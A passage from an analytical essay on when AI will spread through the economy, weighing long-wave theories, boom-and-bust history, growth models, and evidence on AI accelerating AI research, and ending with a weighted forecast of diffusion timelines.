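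Devezas also expected gold to rise until 2010 or 2011 and then lose value against other goods for a decade or two. Gold did peak in 2011, but in October 2025 it passed $4,000 an ounce, far above the 2011 peak even after adjusting for inflation.

Akaev had reached the opposite view of the same decade. In 2009 he and two colleagues forecast a depression lasting until 2017 or 2018, and he later dated the wave's peak to 2006. The depression forecast was closer to what happened, since growth in the rich countries stayed between 1.1% and 2.0% a year from 2011 to 2015. But slow recoveries are common after financial crises, so an economist might have predicted the same thing without using long waves.

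Akaev and Korotayev then made a much more precise forecast. Before some crashes, share prices rise faster and faster while swinging up and down at shorter and shorter intervals. Akaev and Korotayev fitted an equation for this pattern to the Dow Jones share index from 2009 to 2016:

*p*(*t*) = *A* − *m*(*t*c − *t*)^α {1 + *C* cos[ω ln(*t*c − *t*) + φ]}

Here *t*c is the critical time at which the swings become infinitely fast, and the other six letters are constants that the fitting procedure adjusts. The fit put the critical time at 19 October 2017, so they expected an American recession to begin that autumn. Shares kept rising, and the next American recession began in February 2020, with the pandemic. When they fitted a similar equation to data starting in 1933, the critical time moved to 2046. They took the 2017 date as the start of an ordinary recession and 2046 as a possible end of the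 sixth long upswing.

Akaev and Korotayev expected that upswing to begin in about 2018, but world growth slowed in 2019 and output fell in 2020. They also expected oil to stay between $40 and $80 a barrel, perhaps into the 2030s, but it rose above $100 in 2022. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine explain much of this, and a theorist could fairly say that nobody's model included them. But a fifty-year cycle will nearly always include a war or some other large shock, so theorists could nearly always excuse a failed forecast this way.

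Devezas and Akaev could not both have been right about the 2010s. But neither result is evidence against long waves in general, because a theorist can always blame a failed forecast on misdating the peak.

### Perez and the delayed golden age

Perez's main forecast was that computing could bring a golden age, with widely spread benefits, once it had passed its crash and entered deployment. Her examples of earlier golden ages include the Victorian boom of 1850 to 1873 and the boom after the Second World War.

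Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer who met Perez in 2005, has occasionally asked her when computing would reach this stage. She has consistently answered that the necessary financial correction had not yet happened, despite the dot-com crash of 2000 and the banking crisis of 2008. *Articles and Blogs*, a list of her shorter pieces, includes *How to forward a new Golden Age* (2014), *The Golden Age at our Doorsteps* (2021) and *A long delayed golden age* (June 2022).

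The 2022 article gave six reasons for the delay. Three concern the technology:

- Computing replaces mental work instead of manual work, which is a more complicated change.
- It is spreading across the whole world, so more countries and cultures have to adapt.
- Its main infrastructure, the internet, arrived late.

The others concern the circumstances. China became a huge source of manual labour, politicians and business leaders stayed in their posts into their seventies and eighties, and finance, which Perez considered the most serious obstacle, became detached from production. As Digital Economy Dispatch's *Why is Digital Transformation Taking So Long?* (2022) summarises the argument, governments propped up banks while private investors chased cryptocurrencies, space travel and virtual worlds.

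All six reasons may well be true, but the three about technology were already visible when Perez published her main book on the subject in 2002. If the theory could convert them into a number of years, it would have predicted a longer build-out for computing. They also give mixed guidance about AI, which replaces mental work and is global, but can use the existing internet.

A reply in the futures research newsletter Just Two Things, *29 June 2022. Innovation* (2022), questioned whether deployment had been delayed at all. It argued that deployment had begun on schedule after the dot-com crash, with Google, Amazon and Facebook. Shared prosperity had not followed, but earlier deployments had not always brought it either. The deployment of cotton and canals, from 1797 to 1829, saw wage suppression and unrest, and that of steel, from 1893 to 1908, saw extreme inequality. Wladawsky-Berger (2022)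 quotes a similar argument, that the big technology companies were funding their growth by reinvesting their own profits, as Perez says firms do during deployment.

If they are right, computing is near the end of its surge, whereas Perez's view implies that its best decades may still be ahead. Both sides accept the same theory and largely the same facts, but they disagree about which half of the surge the world has been in for more than twenty years.

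The disagreement is mostly about what "deployment" means. If it means use, computing had already spread widely by 2002, when about 60% of Americans were using the internet. Perez is asking whether governments have arranged for most people to benefit. Whether a golden age comes late or early is therefore poor evidence of how fast computers spread.

### Whether a longer delay would refute the theory

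In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), Perez says that computing's build-out and turning point have both now lasted longer than those of any earlier revolution. By the dates in the interview and the newsletter, the gap between start and deployment was 26, 21, 18 and 42 years for the first four revolutions. On Perez's reading, it is at least 55 years for computing.

Even that does not contradict the historical pattern. If the five gaps were independent draws from one distribution, the latest would have a one-in-five chance of being the longest. The record is so short and uneven that the 95% range, calculated with the prediction formula for small samples, extends to about 65 years. A golden age that began as late as 2036 would still fall within it.

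Perez's forecast is also conditional. Perez (2021) wrote in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* that such an age could come, "but only if governments unleash it". In 2025 Perez named three things that governments did before each past golden age. They set a clear direction for investment and equipped the state to pursue it, restrained monopolies and finance, and reversed the rise in inequality. The forecast can still be tested, because if a leading country did all three and stagnated anyway, that would count against the theory.

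But to date the spread of AI, a forecaster would first have to predict when governments will do these things. Perez does not offer a date. In the interview with Lebdioui, she says that past data cannot validly be projected into the future while technology is changing so much, so using her fifty-year surges to date the spread of AI goes against her advice.

Some things that Perez associates with the middle of a surge have appeared, including populism, giant monopolies and growing inequality. This supports her theory, although each is too common to identify the phase reliably.

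### Where AI belongs

Perez (2024) calls AI a possible third leap within the computing revolution, after the microprocessor and the internet. On that view, AI could be due for broad use now, because the revolution as a whole is old enough for its deployment phase.

Her comparison of AI with plastics is also consistent with slow adoption. Nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber were new industrial products in the 1930s. When Perez studied the oil economy in the mid-1970s, she was astonished that everything used oil or electricity or was made of synthetic material. Plastics therefore took up to forty years to become that common, and the same interval from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would end in 2062. Electricity, Perez's other example of a technology that arrived mid-revolution, had its largest effect on American factories in the 1920s, after the next revolution had begun.

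Perez also allows that AI could be a forerunner of a later revolution, as steel, electricity and early computers were, and lay the groundwork for a sixth one based on biotechnology, nanotechnology or new materials. Commercial computers preceded the microprocessor by about twenty years. If the same gap applies to AI, counting from 2022, the sixth revolution would start in about 2042, and its deployment would begin twenty to thirty years after that.

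Leonid Grinin and Korotayev connect AI with a coming sixth wave, whose main breakthroughs they expect in the 2030s. Their list of its key technologies, as Akaev and Korotayev describe it, covers medicine, 3D printing, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and cognitive technology. AI could count under at least three of these. The list is so broad that almost any major breakthrough of the next few decades would seem to confirm their prediction.

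Akaev and Korotayev's own forecast centred on nanotechnology. They thought computing had used up its power to raise productivity and would serve only as a bridge to the next wave. To date the spread of nanotechnology, they used the Japanese economist Hirooka's rule that a core technology takes 25 to 30 years to develop before products based on it spread widely. For example, the transistor appeared in 1948 and the microprocessor in the early 1970s. Nanotechnology began in the mid-1980s, so they expected its products to start spreading widely in about 2016.

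When the rule is applied to AI, the result depends heavily on the starting date. If the count starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, wide use would begin between 2037 and 2042, yet a quarter of American businesses already use AI. If it starts with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, wide use would have begun in the early 1980s.

*The Main Investment Theme Is Still to Embrace the AI Revolution* (Li Xunlei, 2026, in Chinese) treats AI as a fourth technological revolution that has started its own cycle of about fifty years and is still at an early stage. Li, chief economist at the financial firm Zhongtai International, estimates that AI contributes about half a percentage point to American growth. He sees computing power, electricity, data and the redesign of business processes as the main bottlenecks.

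Li also gives figures that could help to date the cycle. Makers of chips, memory and equipment account for 47% of the market value of American companies in the AI supply chain, cloud and network companies for 50%, and companies that sell applications for only 3%. For the internet, applications account for 60%. If value moved towards applications over the next few years, that would suggest AI was moving from build-out to broad use sooner than a fifty-year cycle implies. Share prices are a rough guide, though, because they reflect what investors expect as well as what customers are doing.

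The table gives the timing that each placement implies, assuming that AI's new phase began in 2022 and that a build-out takes 20 to 30 years, except where the theorists give their own dates.

| Role of AI | Who suggests it | When broad use would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Third leap of the computing revolution | Perez | Now, if governments act |
| Part of a sixth wave | Grinin and Korotayev | 2030s |
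| Start of its own fifty-year cycle | Li | 2042 to 2052, with maturity in about 2072 |
| Forerunner of a sixth revolution | Perez, as another possibility | 2062 to 2072 |

These dates are up to fifty years apart, and Perez's 2024 article alone supports both the earliest and the latest. The theory therefore does little to narrow the range until someone settles where AI belongs in the sequence of waves.

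Perez argues that AI belongs to the computing revolution mainly because it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. But dependence on older technology cannot decide whether a technology starts a new revolution. Perez counts both the car and the microprocessor as the start of new revolutions, although the car depended on steel and the microprocessor on electricity.

In 2025 Perez gave three criteria for a revolution. Its technologies must cut costs across the economy, draw on closely related skills, and bring a new infrastructure. She groups AI with electronics, software and the internet on the second criterion, because expertise in one helps with the others. Whether AI meets the third is more open to argument. Fortune (2026) reports that technology companies and AI developers are projected to spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. Someone who regards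 the new data centres as a separate infrastructure, rather than an extension of the internet, could disagree with Perez and call AI a new revolution.

### Whether a crash comes before broad use

Some commentators expect the AI boom to end in the kind of crash that Perez places between build-out and broad use. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) uses her theory to predict one. In *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break*, Labia (2026) sees the record borrowing and soaring valuations as signs of a late-stage mania. Two weeks later, Li described the same boom as being at an early stage.

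A crash in 2027 would fit Perez's scheme badly. In her scheme, the build-out lasts 20 to 30 years before the crash, but 2027 is 56 years after the microprocessor and five years after ChatGPT. A 2027 crash would also be computing's third big one, after those of 2000 and 2008, while her scheme has only one major turning point.

William Gildea, an investment researcher, has studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, far more cases than Perez's five revolutions. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) summarises his study. About 200 of the technologies had booms that required physical construction, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

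With 200 independent cases, the margin of error on that three in four would be about six percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger, because booms in the same decade often collapse together. The share would also be too high if historians recognise booms more easily once they have burst. Still, a one-in-four chance of no bust is enough to show that a crash is not a necessary stage for a single technology. (Perez's claim is about whole revolutions, so the study does not directly refute it.)

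AI resembles the past busts in two ways. Investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. Unlike those busts, AI has paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. To cover those committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or almost 2.7-fold in total.

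Two of Gildea's busts show that a crash is a poor guide to later adoption. Investors lost money on both bicycles and nuclear power, but only bicycles reached most of their potential users. British bicycle makers collapsed in the 1890s, and bicycles went on to become everyday transport for millions of people. American nuclear power had its bust in the 1970s, and its share of the country's electricity later levelled off at about a fifth.

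Share prices can fall because customers do not want a product, which means slow adoption. They can also fall because competition makes the product very cheap, which hurts its makers but speeds up adoption. Krugman (2025) argues in *What history can teach us about AI frenzy* that a technology can transform the economy while the companies that built it go bust. The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling about 13-fold a year, so AI companies could easily lose a lot of money even as adoption proceeds rapidly.

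Crashes have also come at very different points in a technology's spread. Internet use in the United States rose from 20% in 1997 to 60% in 2002, through the dot-com crash. Cars had almost finished replacing horses on American roads by the crash of 1929. The American railway network had reached only about a fifth of its final length by the panic of 1873, judging by its fitted S-curve.

That panic is a common comparison for AI. As EconoFact explains, railway companies borrowed heavily to build far more lines than the country yet needed. When investors stopped buying their bonds, many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks. But Perez also dates the end of the Victorian golden age to 1873, so in her scheme the panic came after railways were already in broad use.

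A crash can still change how fast a technology spreads. It can speed adoption by leaving behind cheap infrastructure, or slow it by cutting off money for firms that were about to adopt the technology. FA Magazine (2025) points out that railway tracks and fibre-optic cables stayed in place after their builders failed, though broad use followed only "after a painful delay". Gildea's figures give a forecaster a reasonable starting estimate of the risk to investors, but not of which effect on adoption would be larger.

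### A model of irregular booms and busts

Booms and busts may be common without following a timetable. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model in which this happens. (An AI winter is a period when funding and interest in AI collapse, as in the late 1980s.) The model contains ten technologies, each linked to about five others. Each technology has a supply *x*, a demand *y*, an investment *z* and a market capacity *u*, the most demand its market can support. They change over time according to

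*x*′ = *bz* − *dx*

*y*′ = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − α*xy*

*z*′ = α*xy* − *cz*

*u*′ = σ max(0, Σ(*y*ₖ − *y*))

where the dashes mean rates of change. Investment adds to supply, supply satisfies demand, and sales attract more investment. In the last equation the sum runs over the linked technologies, so a technology's market grows when its neighbours are in greater demand than it is. The letter α sets how strongly sales attract investment and satisfy demand, and σ sets how strongly growth in one technology enlarges the markets of others.

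In a fixed market, a single technology never establishes itself if α is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, supply and demand settle, and above that they rise and fall in a regular cycle. Once the ten technologies are linked, the cycles become irregular. With α at 0.001, the network overshoots and then settles when σ is 0.001, but goes through erratic booms and busts when σ is 0.005. Later booms and busts are generally larger than earlier ones.

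The irregular behaviour is chaotic, so tiny differences in starting conditions grow until two runs look nothing alike. Roman and Bertolotti started two runs with demand differing by 0.01 and found that the gap grew at a rate of about 0.001 per unit of time. A small error would therefore double about every 690 units, which is fairly slow for a model in which demand in an empty market doubles in about 70. Someone who knew the equations and the starting point very accurately could predict a few swings ahead.

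Nobody has that knowledge of the real economy. If the economy behaves like the chaotic version of the model, the dates of past crashes are little help in predicting the next one. Counts like Gildea's would still be useful, because the frequency of busts can be stable even when their timing is not. Perez's sequence of one build-out, one crash and one golden age would be much less reliable, since the model can produce several crashes in a row.

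It is only a possibility, because Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's settings to illustrate its behaviour and did not estimate them from data on AI. Their closest real-world comparison is with the trade in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership, between 2017 and 2021, and they compare the shapes of the curves by eye. Their σ measures how technologies stimulate one another, not how quickly people adopt them. They recommend more of this stimulus to make growth last longer, although raising it is one cause of the busts in their full model.

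In the model's chaotic version, demand eventually collapses to zero, which does not match the history of major technologies. Demand for railways and computers survived every crash, so the model leaves out whatever kept people using them.

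## Whether past technologies are a fair comparison for AI

Historical diffusion times and productivity delays all come from technologies that people had to improve, install and learn to use. If AI can do some of that work itself, it may spread differently from all of them, whichever wave it belongs to.

### The case for the comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they still expect large effects. But they separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption puts the products to use. Invention can run far ahead of the other two,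 because a model can improve on a benchmark while nobody depends on it.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan lists what slows the later stages: safety, changes to organisations, laws and norms, and the gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably. Self-driving cars took decades, partly because developers had to learn from cars on real roads. Basis Point Insight's *Why the Biggest Revolution May Be Surprisingly Ordinary*, a summary of the essay, gives a medical example, a program from the software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis but performed poorly.

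The standard example for organisations is again the electric factory. A talk published by O'Reilly also uses it, and describes adaptation by whole industries, and sometimes by the law, as the slowest step.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say the argument holds even if AI begins to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the AI. For example, a better model does not change a court's rules of evidence. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who in 2021 described what AI would be like by 2026. He was strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he later conceded, largely wrong about its social effects. One person's record proves little, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring adoption dates from a forecast of capabilities.

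In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey identifies a bottleneck for AI that computers mostly avoided. People can rely on a spreadsheet's arithmetic, but AI can be wrong in ways that look right, so someone accountable for the result has to check it. Frey calls this a verification tax. A firm gains the time AI saves on a draft, minus the time its staff spend checking the draft. With AI assistance, customer-support workers, whose answers are standard and easy to judge, became about 14% more productive, while experienced programmers working on their own code became about 19% slower.

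The programmers were using tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Frey's general point is less dated. A programmer can run automatic tests on new code in minutes, but a client may not discover for years that a contract was badly drafted. Frey expects broad gains to wait for regulators, insurers, professional bodies and courts.

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, focuses more on demand. She notes in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Coyle 2026) that electricity generation makes up only about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%, though the economy could not do without either. As a technology becomes cheap, spending moves to whatever is still scarce, and growth comes from meeting new wants. This is a good reason to doubt the highest growth forecasts but not to expect slow adoption, because the fall in price that shrank electricity's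 share of GDP also put it in every building.

In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) puts AI in the first five years of a fifty-year diffusion. Earlier industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheap clothes, plumbing and bicycles. Lambert thinks AI has given them few things they can touch, and that society now resists change more. A political backlash could stunt AI as it stunted American nuclear power. The fifty-year figure is Lambert's impression, not based on long-wave dates or diffusion curves. Lambert makes a large exception for knowledge work, roughly half of the American economy, where AI is already as fundamental as electricity or soon will be.

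### The case against it

A capable AI agent might carry out the changes a firm must make to use it. It might study how the firm works, write software to connect its old systems, move the records across and teach the staff. With earlier technologies, people had to do this kind of work, such as redrawing factory floor plans for the dynamo and retraining clerks for the mainframe. The agent would also reach the firm over computers and networks that already exist.

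The larger claim is that AI will speed up its own development. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI companies automate their own research and by late 2027 have superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises economists' work on modelling how such feedback would affect growth. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research, so that more output funds more research, which raises output again. Growth can then become hyperbolic. For example, if the growth rate starts at 2% a year and rises in proportion to output, output doubles after 25 years, again after 12.5 more, and again after just over six. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth (growth far above recent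 rates) by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take a middle position. They treat AI as the latest step in at least 200 years of automation, which lets them use history as a guide. In the simplest model they discuss, long-run growth in output per worker is

*g* / (1 − α)

where *g* is the growth of technology and α reflects how much of production machines do. With *g* at 1%, growth is 1.7% a year when α is 0.4 and 10% when α is 0.9. Full automation would remove the limit altogether. However, the model also implies that growth should have risen steadily as machines took over more work, and for most of the twentieth century it did not.

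Their explanation is that growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Suppose half of spending goes on tasks that AI can do and half on tasks that only people can do, and AI then makes the first half free. If people need the two kinds of task in fixed proportions, all the workers move to the second kind and output doubles. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's in-house institute, assumes that tasks can replace one another more easily, in which case output would quadruple.

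Either way, output eventually stops rising, but if it first quadruples in ten years, it grows by about 15% a year over that decade. Bottlenecks of this kind limit how much output can grow, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast it can grow.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

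EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on an index of tasks with checkable answers was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. AI had not yet done major model-training work on its own.

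Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic's earlier progress was comparatively slow, which could make its acceleration look larger. Anthropic also removed material that might help other developers, so the published version lacks much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

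Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce such a result. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of two things:

capability = training compute × efficiency of methods

The growth rates of training compute and efficiency therefore add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency growth has to more than double for the combined rate to double. It must rise 2.5-fold if compute was growing half as fast as efficiency, and threefold if they were growing equally fast. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra rounds the speed-up to between two and three, which gives a four- to ninefold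 rise in labour, then settles on about tenfold because good ideas get harder to find.

That is close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, to which METR gave little weight. The result is sensitive to the starting estimate, though. If the estimate of 1.4 is used instead of 2, labour rises by about 2.6 to 3.2 times, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

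If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the measured pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He says Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but one could appear later, and extrapolating from about a year of faster progress cannot show whether it will.

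In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic introduced a separate measure of how far AI has taken over its research. In August 2026 its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports in *Anthropic: Claude Now Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* that the company listed about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude models rate how much of each one AI did. None of the work was fully autonomous.

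On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 1% to 26% in six months implies a diffusion time of about seven months. Electric motors took about 30 years to spread through American factories. Anthropic is an extreme case, since its staff build the tool they are adopting and need nobody's permission to reorganise, but it shows how quickly AI can take over work when the usual obstacles are absent.

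### Which delays AI could shorten

The obstacles to past technologies involved learning, building things, law, and trust. AI would help much more with some of these than with others.

| Source of delay | Past example | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use the technology | Offices that used personal computers as terminals | Redesigning procedures, writing software, training staff | Agreement among managers and staff |
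| Building networks | Railways, power stations | Planning and design | Data centres, power lines, robots |
| Replacing old equipment | Factory shafts and belts, horses | Switching from one program to another | Machines and buildings that still work |
| Law | Public institutions 20 to 30 years behind, by Perez's account | Drafting rules, analysing evidence | Votes, court cases, negotiations |
| Trust | Self-driving cars | Simulated tests, automatic checks | A safety record in real use |

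Engineers knew about the gains from electrifying factories by 1901, and after that factories waited mostly for equipment, power and buildings. Electrification is therefore a poor example of slow learning, though it is the favourite one. An AI that could have designed the perfect electric factory in 1901 would have spared owners some bad advice, but they would still have had to build the factory.

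Computers are a better case for the optimists. Firms kept their old procedures for years after buying the machines, though nothing physical stopped them from changing. If AI can redesign office work and carry out most of the change, this delay could be much shorter. Much of today's AI is used for office work, so the delay for computers may overstate the delay for AI in offices, while the delay for electricity is still a reasonable guide for AI in factories.

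How much time AI saves overall depends on whether the delays happen one after another or at the same time. Suppose a technology needs ten years of learning, ten of construction, and ten for laws to adapt and people to trust it. If these happen one after another and AI makes the learning ten times faster, the total falls from 30 years to 21. If all three happen at once, the total is ten years with or without the faster learning.

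Law and trust are the hardest to judge. A government can change a rule in a week if it wants to, so the delay is not fixed, and AI could also lengthen it. Frey cites an emergency court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell in which opposing lawyers found citations invented by AI. Such errors give courts a reason to demand more checking. Frey also warns that firms that stop hiring junior lawyers and analysts will later have fewer experts to do that checking.

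### Effects that need no wide diffusion

The time a technology takes to spread does not limit how soon it can have effects that require only a few users. Nuclear weapons changed war while only a handful of states had them, and the time telephones took to reach 90% of households would not have helped anyone predict when that change would come.

Automated AI research is an event of this kind. It could happen inside two or three companies while most firms were still using AI to write emails. The researchers don't need to persuade customers or get a regulator's approval for each experiment, and they can test many of their results the same day. They need chips and electricity, so construction could still slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about organisations and laws has much less force here, because it concerns what happens after a product leaves the laboratory.

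Even if AI automates research quickly, the results will take time to affect the economy. A drug that AI designs in an afternoon still has to go through trials, and then doctors have to prescribe it. A robot needs a factory to build it. A forecaster should therefore estimate separate dates for automated research and its economic effects, and use the record of how past technologies spread only for the effects.

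The record of past technologies becomes a less reliable guide once AI research is automated. Firms might then be adopting AI that can run whole departments, and how quickly they took up chatbots or motors would be weak evidence of how quickly they would adopt it. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, reports that in some economic models years of progress are compressed into months, but that experts still disagree considerably.

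### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record) and 401 members of the public about American economic growth. Respondents gave an overall forecast and another for a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth.

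| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | If progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. They answered before METR's assessment, and when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research, so they might give it a higher chance today. Their growth forecasts might not change much, because the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s even if AI had overtaken people by 2030.

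Across the whole survey, Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better evidence on the pace of AI research, such as METR's, addresses the smaller disagreement, about timing.

Individual forecasters gave wide ranges for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress. The economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1% and 7%, and the AI experts' were 2.3% and 9.3%. Some experts expected growth well above 10%.

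Anthropic's scenarios go much higher. Korinek and colleagues describe modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. Coyle quotes the growth rates, and *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the share of the economy's tasks done with AI. The diffusion times in the table follow from the paper's assumption that AI use starts at 10% of suitable tasks in mid-2026 and rises along a logistic curve.

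| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Implied diffusion time | 19 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Karger's survey and Korinek and colleagues both cite diffusion studies, but long waves play no part in the reasons the survey's respondents gave or in how Korinek and colleagues chose their numbers. Many economists in the survey cited base rates and adoption lags, and the survey itself cites Comin and Hobijn for the point that powerful technologies can take decades to spread. Korinek and colleagues also cite Comin and Hobijn, along with Griliches on hybrid corn and David on electricity, as a reason why AI might spread more slowly than chatbots have so far.

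The citations have had little influence on the numbers. Even the modest scenario has a diffusion time of 19 years, against about 30 for electric motors. If AI spread at the motors' speed, people would be using it for about 16% of suitable tasks in 2030 instead of 20%. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, and the median answer was higher, with people using AI by 2030 for 40% of the work it could do.

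Diffusion also explains less of the gap between the scenarios than AI's capability does. In the paper, AI's effect on productivity depends on the product of three factors: the share of tasks it can handle, the share of those for which people use it, and the gain on each task. This product is twenty times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Wider use triples it, and the other two factors together multiply it by almost 7. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but spread only as far as in the modest one, its effect would be a third of that in the extreme scenario, which is still more than in the substantial scenario.

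Faster research raises labour productivity surprisingly little, by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios, because physical work holds the research back. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Putting weights on the two cases

A forecaster who finds both cases plausible does not have to choose between them to estimate, for example, the date when AI will do or help with half of all tasks in the American economy, measured by value. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, that share was about 1.4% in mid-2026.

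If the scenarios' curves continue past 2030, the extreme scenario reaches half in about 2032 and the modest one in about 2048. Giving the modest scenario the 30-year diffusion time of electric motors moves its date to about 2054. Rough round numbers for the two cases, counted from the start of 2027, might then be:

- Ordinary diffusion: a median of 20 years, with an 80% chance of between 10 and 40.
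- AI speeds its own diffusion: a median of 5 years, with an 80% chance of between 2.5 and 10.

Each case is a lognormal distribution, in which taking twice as long as the median is exactly as likely as taking half as long. The combined chance of reaching half within *t* years is

*P*(*t*) = *w* × *P*ordinary(*t*) + (1 − *w*) × *P*fast(*t*)

where *w* is the weight on ordinary diffusion.

| Weight on ordinary diffusion | Weight on faster diffusion | Median (years) | 80% range (years) |
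|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20 | 10 to 40 |
| 75% | 25% | 16 | 4.3 to 36 |
| 50% | 50% | 10 | 3.2 to 32 |
| 25% | 75% | 6.3 | 2.7 to 23 |
| 0% | 100% | 5 | 2.5 to 10 |

Lowering confidence in ordinary diffusion from 100% to 75% brings the median forward by only four years, from 2047 to about 2043. But the early end of the range moves from 2037 to 2031 and the chance of reaching half within five years rises from 0.5% to 13%, which matters far more than the median to anyone preparing for a sudden change.

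Averaging the two medians would be a mistake, because with equal weights the average is 12.5 years, while the combined median is 10. On a ratio scale, the combined range of about three to 32 years is also much wider than either case alone would suggest.

The medians and ranges are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably use 30 years instead of 20. The weights are harder to defend, because no set of past technologies shows how often a technology has sped up its own diffusion. METR's assessment is a reason to raise the weight on the fast case, but only for the part of the argument about research. The flat productivity figures that Frey cites are a reason to lower that weight.

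Forecasters can revise these weights fairly soon. On the scenarios' curves, AI would be used in about 2.6% of all tasks in mid-2028 under modest change and 12% under extreme change. Suppose a forecaster gives the fast and ordinary cases equal weight and thinks a share above 7% would be nine times as likely in the fast case. Observing a share above 7% would raise the weight on the fast case from 50% to 90%.
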